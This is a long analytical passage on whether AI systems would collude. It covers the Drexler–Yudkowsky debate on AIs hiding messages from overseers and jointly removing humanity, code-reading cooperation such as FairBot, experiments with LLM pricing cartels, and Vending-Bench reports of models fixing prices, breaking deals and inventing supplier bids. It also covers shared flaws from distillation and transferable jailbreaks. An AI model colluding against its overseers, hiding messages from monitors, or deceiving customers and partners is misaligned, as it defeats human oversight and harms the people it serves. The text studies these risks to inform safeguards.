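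The colonial example counts against Drexler's design only if the AI systems can bargain. His proposers and critics would not meet, and two models whose only contact was a single written plan would be more like the suspects than the colonisers. According to the post, they could still hide messages in ordinary text, using odd phrasing that only another superintelligence would notice. An overseer might make this harder by having a separate model rewrite every plan before the critics saw it, but the plan's design could still carry a message.

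Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate with one another, but asked how people could use them to protect the world once stronger ones arrived six months later. Drexler answered that people could use them to build defences in advance, with some AI systems looking for possible attacks and others for ways to stop those attacks. Yudkowsky thought it safer to build one AI that worked on a single engineering problem and had no reason to think about minds. Systems that police one another have to become good at understanding deception, which is the skill they would need to plot together.

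### Programs that can read each other's code

Drexler's conditions for making collusion harder include one-off decisions, because a system that cheats its partners in a single round can't be punished in later ones. But programs that can read each other's code may be able to cooperate even in a single round.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program instead of a decision, and the programs can read one another's text before they act. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both cartel members submit this program, they both keep the price high and earn 10. A member that submits a different program faces a low price and earns at most 4. Cheating no longer brings in 18, because the other program reacts before the round begins.

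Tennenholtz proved more generally that, with any number of players, programs of this kind can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. Economists already knew a similar theorem for games that repeat forever, where the threat of later punishment sustains these outcomes. The programs can sustain them in a single round because they can read each other's code.

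This cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one program, without changing what it does, is enough to make the other defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) found a sturdier method based on mathematical proof. A program called FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

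It is not obvious what happens when FairBot meets a copy of itself, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Barasz and colleagues show that they cooperate. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The argument has three steps:

1. If a proof of P exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. Anyone who reads FairBot's code can prove this.
2. A result in logic called Löb's theorem covers exactly this situation. If a logical system can prove that "P is provable" implies P, then it can prove P.
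3. So a proof of P exists, both copies find it, and both cooperate.

The copies don't settle on mutual defection, because FairBot never looks for a proof of defection and defects only when its search for a proof of cooperation fails. No program can exploit it if the logic it uses never proves anything false, an assumption that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes explicit in its version of the derivation. Two FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate, because the proof depends on what the programs do, not on how their code is written. The 2016 paper extends the result to programs that can search for only a limited time.

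Other programs cooperate by simulating each other. Caspar Oesterheld proposed one that cooperates unconditionally with some small probability, such as 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. The 5% stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. A cartel member that always cheated against this program would earn 18 in 5% of cases and 4 in the rest, or 4.7 on average, which is less than the 10 it would earn by cooperating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* widens the range of agreements that such programs can reach, but proves that they cannot reach all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers. A designer who denied them a shared source would therefore rule out some deals.

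People have no program to submit to such a game, and another result suggests how they might fare. FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everybody, which Barasz and colleagues consider wasteful. They designed a second program, PrudentBot, that cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against any program that cooperates unconditionally. An AI system that reasoned like PrudentBot would likewise make deals with rivals that could refuse to cooperate, but would exploit people who trusted it no matter what it did.

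These theorems apply to short programs that other programs can analyse. Present AI systems consist of billions of numbers, and nobody can prove how one will behave by reading them. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares coordinating this way to people trying to coordinate by looking at one another's brain scans. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, the cryptographer Wei Dai expects AI systems to coordinate much more easily than people do, for example by merging into a single agent that pursues a combination of their goals. *A Common-Sense Case* describes how rival systems could jointly build a successor with a weighted average of their goals, check its design, and hand over their resources to it.

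Systems that did this would have to write down their own goals precisely and verify that the successor had them. That would mean solving the alignment problem, which we assume people have not done. So the danger from readable code comes mainly from systems that are better at AI research than their makers. Weaker systems would have to rely on prediction, reputation or plain bargaining, which leave much more room for mistrust.

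### Whether some AI systems would side with people

A commenter on Drexler's post who disputed Yudkowsky's argument saw no reason why AI systems should side with one another against people. Two systems with unrelated goals would compete for control of the same world. If they remove humanity together, they must then face each other, and the stronger will eventually defeat the weaker, which can foresee this from the start.

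Suppose the weaker system would have a 10% chance of winning the final fight. If people offered it a secure 15% of the world's resources in return for its help, it should accept. The stronger system could offer 20%, but the weaker one would have to believe that the stronger one would keep its promise after it no longer needed an ally. If AI systems can inspect each other or merge, the weaker one has some reason to believe the promise, and the coalition could last.

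The same reader described the contest as strictly zero-sum, meaning that one side can gain only what the other loses. If that were true of two AI systems, they could never gain by plotting together. Others in the discussion showed with simple payoffs that it is not true. Suppose an AI system gets 1 if it ends up with control of the world and 0 if it does not:

| Outcome | First system | Second system | Total |
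|---|---|---|---|
| The first system takes control | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The second system takes control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People switch both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the two systems overthrow humanity and then toss a coin for control, which each values at 1, each expects 0.5. If people switch them both off, each gets 0, so both prefer to collude. To make the game zero-sum, each system would have to put as much negative value on the other's success as it put positive value on its own, so that losing to the other counted as −1. The coin toss would then be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, no better than being switched off. A system that aims to make paperclips has no particular reason to value the success of one that aims to make staples negatively.

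Yudkowsky agreed that two AI systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but doubted that anyone could build such a pair with present methods. His critic thought it would be easy to reverse a system's goals. Developers can reverse a reward during training, as Google's researchers did with their solver and critic, but it is harder to know whether a system has adopted the reward as its goal.

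The critic replied that the last row of the payoff table will not happen, because somebody will control the world in the long run. With people as a third player, exactly one of the three gets 1, so the total is constant. But even this version does not protect people. If each of the three starts with a one-in-three chance, any two that unite against the third raise their chances to one in two each. Two AI systems gain by uniting against people, but an AI system and people gain just as much by uniting against the other AI, so the payoffs alone don't determine which alliance will form. The main point in dispute is therefore Yudkowsky's claim that people cannot take part in the bargaining, and the size of the prize matters much less.

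Fighting also destroys things. If a war between two equally matched AI systems would ruin a fifth of everything, each could expect 40% of the original total from fighting and 50% from an agreed even split. This gives them a reason to settle with each other, but also with people.

The number of plotters affects how large a reward people would need to offer to break up a plot. Suppose twenty systems have a 50% chance of succeeding together and would share the gains equally, so each expects 2.5% of the total. If one informer could ruin the plot, promising 5% to the first system that informed would tempt any member that thought people more likely than not to keep their word. If only two systems were plotting, each would expect 25%, and the same promise would fail even if they trusted it completely. The calculation supports Drexler's view of the value of having many systems, but it assumes that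 people could tell a true report from a false one made by a system trying to get rid of a rival.

A more hopeful version of the counter-argument assumes that developers have partly aligned their systems. Suppose two systems both wanted to keep people alive, but one wanted to dull their pleasures and the other wanted to heighten them. The obvious compromise would be to keep people alive and leave their pleasures alone. Systems that shared some concern for people would be natural allies, as the democracies were in the Second World War. Another reader objected that the Soviet Union did much of the fighting in that war, and that democracies often work with autocracies when it suits them. The person who made the argument did not expect people to stay in charge. At best, such an alliance would produce fairly kind AI rulers.

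### Drexler's conditions and the industry of 2026

Drexler's conditions describe a system that somebody has designed with care. The AI industry as a whole meets few of them.

A few companies make the most capable models. By the cartel formula, four identical sellers would need a discount factor δ of only 0.75 to keep a price agreement going. If each of the four ran a million copies of a single model, there might still in effect be only four decision-makers.

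**Copies.** Millions of agents running on the same model are not millions of possible defectors. In the example of the plot that needs all twenty members, the chance of success was one in a million because each member decided independently. If the twenty systems were five copies each of four models, and all copies of a model decided alike, the chance would be one in sixteen. With copies of a single model, it would be one in two. Copies may also be much harder to bribe. Twenty systems with different goals have to divide the gains of a plot, but twenty copies that want the same outcome do not, so each could value the plot at 50% instead of 2.5%.

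Drexler accepts that designers should sometimes count many copies as a single source of information. He adds that limits on communication still work on copies, since two copies that cannot exchange messages cannot share new information. In his design, the critics should also be different models from the proposers. But even models from different companies have learned from much of the same text and may share flaws.

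One of Drexler's readers doubted that anyone could limit communication between models that work over the internet, where most of their economic value lies. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this doubt, because the developer had meant to isolate the models involved. Drexler replied that flawed security in some channels does not show that every safeguard would fail. That is a fair point about what is possible, but a buyer of AI services has little way to check which channels are closed.

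An agent that remembers earlier work and deals with the same counterparts every day is in a repeated game, with a discount factor δ close to 1. Frequently replacing or resetting agents would lower δ. If an agent had an even chance of being replaced before the next round and did not care what happened after that, its δ could not exceed 0.5, which is too low to sustain the cartel with profits of 18, 10 and 4. But an agent that expected its successor to share its goals might care about the future as much as before. Models also learn from a large part of everything people have written, so it would be hard to keep them from knowing that other AI systems exist and that developers use AI systems to check one another.

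Whether one defector could stop a plot among AI systems depends on the plot's goal. A scheme to pass a faulty design through a panel of critics fails as soon as one critic objects. Stealing data or copying a model to an outside computer may need only one or two systems, and a defector's warning helps only if somebody acts on it in time.

The conditions are easiest to meet inside a single organisation. A hospital could buy its diagnostic system from one company and its auditing system from another, give neither access to the other's messages, and have both start each case without memory of the last. This would cost more than buying everything from one supplier, and the hospital would lose conveniences such as an assistant that remembers its patients. Drexler is probably right that engineers could build such arrangements, but competition gives AI companies little reason to do so unless customers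 ask for it or the law requires it.

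## Collusion and mutual checking in experiments with AI agents

In the cartel formula, collusion depends on how much sellers value the future and how quickly they notice cheating. Researchers can test this with AI agents because they can calculate a simulated market's competitive price beforehand and measure how far above it the agents' prices settle. They have no comparable benchmark for AI systems that plot against people, so most experiments on collusion between AI agents are about prices.

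### Programs that learned to raise prices

Calvano and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices against one another in a simulated market. The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each kept a table with an entry for every price it could charge after every possible pair of last-round prices, and the entry estimated the profit that would follow in the long run. A program usually chose the price with the highest entry but sometimes tried another at random. After each round, it updated the entry for the price it had chosen:

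new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit this round + δ × highest entry for the next round)

Here δ is the weight on future profit, as in the cartel formula, and α sets how quickly new results replace old ones. If α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old entry is 40, the profit is 3 and the highest next entry is 42, then the new entry is 0.85 × 40 + 0.15 × (3 + 0.95 × 42), or about 40.4.

This rule does not mention cooperation, but the programs still settled on prices above the competitive level and learned to punish price cuts. When one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually raised their prices again. They never exchanged messages, so the collusion was tacit.

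Some economists doubt that such programs really coordinate. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, lists studies that trace the high prices to too little exploration, since a program that rarely tries a low price may never learn that undercutting is profitable. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, add that Q-learning needs long and costly training, and that competitors can easily exploit the trained program.

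The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Lee summarises a study by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because if it were simply better at finding the right price, a station should have gained from it even when its rival had none. Assad and colleagues could not see which stations used the software, so they inferred it from changes in how stations set prices.

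### Language models as sellers

Language models need no special training to set prices. Fish and colleagues began their experiments with GPT-4 and have extended them since, most recently in August 2026. In their main experiment, two agents sold similar products for 300 rounds. Each received all the prices from the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profit. Because the model has no memory between rounds, each agent wrote notes for its next turn. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was a computer.

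If a unit costs $1 to make, the competitive price in this market is $1.47, and a single owner of both products would charge $1.92. The researchers tried two sets of instructions, each with a sentence that a shop owner could easily write without thinking about collusion. One repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The other pointed out that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to those of a monopoly.

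The agents' notes suggested that they were trying to avoid a price war. To find out whether this concern affected their prices, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

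The result holds up fairly well. It reappeared with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. It also reappeared when the two sellers had different instructions, though the seller with the undercutting instructions earned more than its rival. Telling agents to prefer early profits to late ones barely changed the average price ($1.685 against $1.689).

High prices could also result from incompetence rather than collusion. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, tested this in a market where firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Against a program that always produced the competitive amount, GPT-4 found its own best output in all three runs. When two copies of GPT-4 played each other, they held back production, and average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the competitive level. GPT-4 could therefore find the competitive outcome,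 but did not settle on it when its rival would also hold back.

The researchers then simulated five firms of different sizes, all run by GPT-4. Prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive level. The four larger firms cut production, while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than it would have under competition and earned over twice its competitive profit. Small firms have long exploited human cartels in the same way.

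### When the collusion weakens

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) changed one feature of the market at a time. They used an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and the same demand formula as Fish and colleagues. They ran ten simulations of each arrangement, each lasting up to 1,000 rounds.

Two patient agents, whose instructions set δ at 0.95, charged an average of $1.80, or 22% above the competitive price. Two agents told to care only about the current round charged the competitive price. When one agent was patient and the other was not, the average price was 10% above the competitive price.

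The figure fell to 7% when one of two patient agents could not see its rival's past prices. In one run, the better-informed agent raised its price to $1.65, but the other stayed at $1.60, and the first then undercut it at $1.55. The result fits an extension of the cartel formula in which a rival notices a price cut only some of the time. With the earlier profits of 18, 10 and 4, the threshold for δ is 0.57 if the rival notices every cut and 0.73 if it notices half.

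The researchers also varied the number of sellers. They reported prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. These figures understate the markups and make five sellers look almost enough to end collusion. They compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers join. In this market it equals 1 + 0.25/(1 − s), where s is the share of potential customers that each seller serves. With two sellers, s is about 0.47 and the competitive price is $1.47. With five, s is about 0.20 and the competitive price is $1.31. The table compares each price with the competitive price for that number of sellers.

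| Sellers | Agents' average price | Competitive price | Price a single owner would charge | Agents' price above competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 15% |

With three sellers, the agents charged the monopoly price. With five, they never settled on a price within 1,000 rounds but still overcharged customers by about 15%. Adding sellers weakened collusion, but by less than the published figures suggest.

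Keppo and colleagues also ran two tests with mismatched sellers. When they paired the language model with a Q-learning program, the two never settled. Prices were 2% above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning, and 8% above if it had not. The language model held its price steady and wrote that it hoped to encourage cooperation, while the program kept jumping between prices. But pairing the model with a version less than half its size barely reduced collusion. The agents took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195, and prices were still 21% above the competitive level. The larger model held a steady price, and the smaller one learned to follow.

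The paper's title calls collusion between AI agents fragile, but its results with a more capable model, GPT-5 mini, are less reassuring. Two patient agents charged 57% above the competitive price, compared with 36% when one agent was impatient and 42% when one was poorly informed. Differences between the agents again reduced collusion, but the mismatched pairs still charged more than DeepSeek's well-matched pair.

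Lee studied sellers that use models from different companies, which is closer to a real market. Four agents competed for 200 rounds, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Lee measured collusion as the share of a perfect cartel's extra profit that the sellers captured. Four copies of Anthropic's Claude captured 79%, four of Google's Gemini 72%, and four of DeepSeek's model 24%. Four copies of OpenAI's model earned less than competitive sellers would have, but only because their prices drifted far above what a perfect cartel would charge and drove customers away.

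Mixing the models had no consistent effect. Two Gemini and two Claude agents captured 92%, more than either model did among its own copies, but one agent from each company captured only 2%. On average, mixed markets captured 31% and single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the individual effects of mixing is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Lee made, so the 2% result may also be due to chance.

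The variety seems to come from the models' habits. In every run, every Gemini agent opened at $3.00 and every Claude agent at $2.50, and prices then fell until the agents stopped reacting to one another. Gemini's high opening price raised market prices, but it also cost Gemini money, because the other agents settled a few cents below Gemini's price and sold more. In four of the twenty all-Gemini markets, prices stayed at $3.00. Each seller there earned less than half its competitive profit, and the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

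Two OpenAI agents out of four were enough to keep almost every market from settling. This offers some hope that one unpredictable seller can ruin a cartel, much as Drexler wants one defector to ruin a plot. But the average price in the market the OpenAI agents shared with two Gemini agents was $2.06, against a competitive price of $1.33, so preventing an understanding between sellers did not make them compete.

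### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues did this with GPT-5 mini, two patient agents charged about $1.04, barely more than the product cost to make. The researchers point out that firms may have no reason to add such an instruction, and that a regulator would struggle to check whether a firm had added it.

Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) with pairs of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. A written prohibition did not reduce collusion, but an outside system that enforced the rules did.

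Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared three remedies, using a DeepSeek model in the market of Fish and colleagues. With the instructions that had produced the highest prices, the two agents' average price was 57% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. The remedies worked as follows:

- A warning that someone was monitoring the market brought this down to 24%.
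- Hidden damages brought it down to 8%. The simulation subtracted a sum from each seller's profit, which grew with the chance of detection and with how much the seller had already overcharged. The agents saw only that high prices earned them less.
- A third seller that picked random prices around $1.47 pushed the two agents' average to about $1.33, below the new competitive price of $1.38.

Garra ran each test only seven times, with one model, so the exact figures could easily change. The order makes sense, though, because damages and a new competitor change what the agents earn, while a warning only changes what they read. Hidden damages would be hard to copy outside a laboratory because of the knowledge problem, since a regulator would need to know the competitive price and therefore every seller's costs.

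Deshpande and Jacobson replaced one or two of the largest of their five firms with simple programs that, each round, chose the most profitable output given what the others had just produced. Replacing one firm lowered prices, and replacing the top two, which held 60% of the market, brought prices almost to the competitive level. The other three firms still used GPT-4 and adjusted to their new rivals without being told to. A regulator might therefore get most of the benefit of competitive prices by controlling a few large sellers, if it could make them use a program that is bad at cooperating.

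These remedies assume that the colluding parties are competitors. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of customers' AI shopping assistants. Adding more sellers might not help those customers.

Antitrust rules are hard to apply here because they generally require an agreement. Prosecutors may hold the owner responsible instead. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

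### Cartels among vending machines

In the pricing experiments, agents could communicate only through their prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives agents more freedom. In its Vending-Bench simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, buying stock, negotiating with suppliers and answering customers. The model is instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In the Arena, a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, trade goods and send money. According to TechFeed, the agents in a July 2026 round knew their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which.

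According to Futurism, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena in February 2026. The price of bottled water rose to $3, and the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

Its successor Opus 4.8 behaved better, though perhaps not for the best reason. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes private reasoning in which the model judged a proposed deal with a rival named George "risky and probably against the rules". An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, turned down collusion because "ethics and integrity matter more". A model that refuses only because it fears punishment might collude if it expected to get away with it.

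The improvement did not last. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, published in June, Claude Fable 5 played against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and was the only one to start price collusion. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

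The July round brought together OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

Hypothetical sales figures show why. If each machine sold 50 bottles a day at $2.15, each would make a daily profit of $32.50. If Sol won half of each rival's customers with the one-cent cut, it would sell 100 bottles and make $64. Its customers would save one cent a bottle and still pay 43% more than the drink cost Sol.

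Vending Times (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 also invented supplier bids in Andon Labs' tests and ignored customer complaints that should have led to refunds. Sol still finished first, with a final balance of about $7,400, against $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi, according to TechFeed, though a single contest is weak evidence about which tactics work. The figure of $11,182 that some reports give for Opus 5 is its score from playing alone, a test that averages five separate runs according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

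### From fixing prices to plotting against people

These cartels are only weak evidence that AI systems will unite against humanity, as Yudkowsky expects. The agents treated customers badly, but they were following their owners' orders to make money, and high prices make money. A plot against people in general would require AI systems to betray their owners, which none of the pricing agents had any reason to do.

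Price-fixing is also an unusually easy form of collusion. Sellers in a simulated market can see one another's prices every round and respond to a price cut in the next, over hundreds of rounds. A seller that trusts the wrong rival loses one round's profit. Systems that tried to seize power together might get only one attempt, could not see most of one another's preparations, and would risk being switched off if an ally reported them. Drexler's conditions are meant to create these obstacles.

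The broken agreements offer little reassurance, just as the cartels give little cause for alarm. Each Arena agent was trying to increase its own bank balance, so it could gain by betraying its partners. Two systems that wanted the same outcome would have no such incentive. When Sol did betray its partners, it kept almost all of the overcharge. A defector protects people only if breaking the deal restores what the deal took from them, as when a critic reports a fault that the others agreed to hide.

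The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Vending Times that it is unclear whether the models recognise they are in an experiment. A model that thinks it is playing a business game may see a cartel as a legitimate move, as lying is in poker. It might be more scrupulous with real customers, or it might treat them as part of another game.

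The pricing experiments offer more evidence about how to separate AI systems that are supposed to check one another. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, the agents coordinated through prices alone, so blocking messages is not enough when systems can observe one another's actions. Lee found that using models from different companies did not reliably prevent collusion. Someone choosing a critic for an AI planner would learn more from testing the two together than from checking that different companies made them.

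### Whether agents check one another

For many AI systems in a market to restrain a bad one, they must notice trouble and act on it, as well as avoid forming cartels. Having more systems does not guarantee that they will notice or act.

When several people witness an emergency, each may assume that somebody else will call for help. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Teams of AI agents might behave the same way, especially if every agent has its own task and checking is nobody's job.

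Suppose an agent working alone checks for a certain fault 90% of the time, but each agent in a team of ten checks only 20% of the time because it expects the others to. If the ten decide independently, the chance that at least one checks is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, about the same as for the agent working alone. If they are copies that all decide alike, the chance is only 20%. An agent that does check and finds the fault may still leave it for another agent to fix.

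The critic in Google's training experiment did not have this problem, because it earned points whenever the solver lost them. An agent rewarded only for finishing its own task has no such reason to look for faults in others. Whether AI systems check one another may therefore depend more on whether that is their job than on how many of them there are.

This weakens Altman's comparison with a crowd of good people that contains the occasional bad one. Most AI systems will be doing their users' work, and a company that pays for a booking agent has little reason to pay for the extra computing needed to investigate someone else's agent. Within one company, a manager can assign one agent to check the others. Checking between rival companies would require a regulator or an agreement among the companies.

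## Flaws that competing AI systems share

Even if every AI system in a market checks the others and none of them colludes, they could all miss the same fault because they share a weakness. Engineers are familiar with such correlated failures, in which whatever breaks the main machine also breaks its backup. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had thirteen emergency diesel generators, but after a tsunami in March 2011, only one could still supply power.

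### Why extra systems may add so little

Suppose five AI systems review the plans for a bridge, and each overlooks a dangerous fault 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five overlook it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

Now suppose that half of each system's failures come from a cause that affects all five at once, such as an error in a textbook they all learned from. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, after the Greek letter they use for the shared portion. The shared cause occurs in 5% of cases, and all five systems then fail. In the other 95%, each system fails independently about 5.3% of the time, and all five fail together less than once in a million cases. Overall, all five fail together in almost exactly 5% of cases, or one in 20.

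| Number of systems | All fail, if no failures are shared | All fail, if a tenth are shared | All fail, if half are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% | 5.00% |

When half the failures are shared, adding a second system nearly halves the risk that every system fails, but adding a fourth or even a hundredth system makes almost no difference. Making the systems less alike reduces the risk much more. If only a tenth of the failures were shared, five systems would all fail in 1% of cases, a rate that no number of the more similar systems could achieve.

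Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the techniques fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the risk stays at 10%. A cause of failure often affects some systems and not others, so the actual risk usually lies between these extremes. Nobody knows how much of the risk is shared for the most dangerous AI failures, because these have been too rare to count.

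### Rival funds that sold at the same time

In the week of 6 August 2007, hedge funds that used computers to pick shares lost heavily, although the American stock market ended the week slightly higher. One Goldman Sachs fund lost about 30% of its value that week. The funds competed for investors and kept their formulas secret. Many bought shares they expected to do well and bet against shares they expected to do badly, so that a general rise or fall in the market would cancel out.

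In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that the losses probably began when at least one large fund sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash. This pushed down the price of shares that other funds owned and pushed up the price of shares they had bet against. As those funds reached their own loss limits, they sold too. Khandani and Lo simulated a simple, similar strategy, with heavy borrowing, on that week's prices. It lost about a quarter of its value from Tuesday to Thursday, then gained about 24% on Friday. A fund using this strategy would have recovered most of its loss unless it sold on Thursday.

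The funds came to hold many of the same shares without needing to agree, because they had studied the same price records and academic research. Their secrecy made it hard for any of them to see how much their holdings overlapped.

Unlike the tsunami, which hit the generators from outside, the trouble in 2007 seems to have started with one fund and spread because the others were similar. Trouble could spread among AI agents in the same way. Suppose a forged report convinces one company's purchasing agent that a supplier is about to close, and the agent places a large order. Other companies' agents, if equally easy to fool, might treat the order as proof that the report is true.

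### Where shared flaws come from

AI companies train their models on much of the same text, including Wikipedia, public computer code and large collections of web pages. If thousands of those pages give an outdated dose for a drug, models from every company may repeat it. The companies' training methods are also similar. Developers usually teach a model to predict text, then adjust its behaviour using ratings from people or other AI systems. Companies also copy methods that work. For example, several have adopted parts of Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a written set of principles guides training.

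Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many developers adapt an existing one. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family in March 2026. Two companies that built their products on Qwen may compete fiercely, but both products will contain any flaw from Qwen's original training unless somebody removes it.

Models can also inherit flaws through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a strong model's answers. The new model learns the strong model's mistakes along with its knowledge, unless someone filters them out. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement"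 of how these companies build their models. They accused DeepSeek of distilling Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, and Moonshot of extracting millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models.

According to the agencies, five of the six companies targeted Claude models and four targeted GPT models. If they are right, these companies' models were trained partly on output from some of the same models. Kimi K3, which joined a GPT model and a Claude model in the vending machine cartel of July 2026, may therefore have been more similar to them than it appeared. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development. Anthropic had made a similar complaint in February, saying that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to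 Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026).

Some of the evidence comes from Chinese developers themselves. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026) reports the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Qwen. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese.

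Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, so a distilled model may still differ from its teacher in many ways.

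The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, warns that distilled models may not keep the original's safety guardrails. A distilled model could then share the original's flaws but lack its protections. The US agencies suggested that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. If a company did this to several distillers, it could plant the same hidden errors in several competing models.

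A 2023 experiment suggests that distillation can also pass on security weaknesses. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of odd characters that made a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The same strings worked in most attempts against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and about two thirds of attempts against Google's PaLM 2, even though the researchers had no access to the internals of either model. They thought the GPT models might be especially vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

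Competitors also share suppliers. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of internet traffic, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude on the same day. Businesses that used one as a backup for the other would have had neither. Scale AI and similar companies have supplied ratings and written examples to several competing laboratories, so a mistake in the instructions they give their raters and writers could affect all of those laboratories' models.

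### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar the mistakes of different models are. They used answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and from 349 models to another set of 12,032. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. Among the 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

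Choosing models from different companies helped less than one might expect. On the set with 71 models, two models from the same company shared wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. But when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they shared wrong answers more than 13 points more often than models of average accuracy. On the larger set, a shared company and a shared underlying architecture each added about 7 points, and higher accuracy added 5.

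Models from different companies can also be less independent than their names suggest. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer who bought one to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

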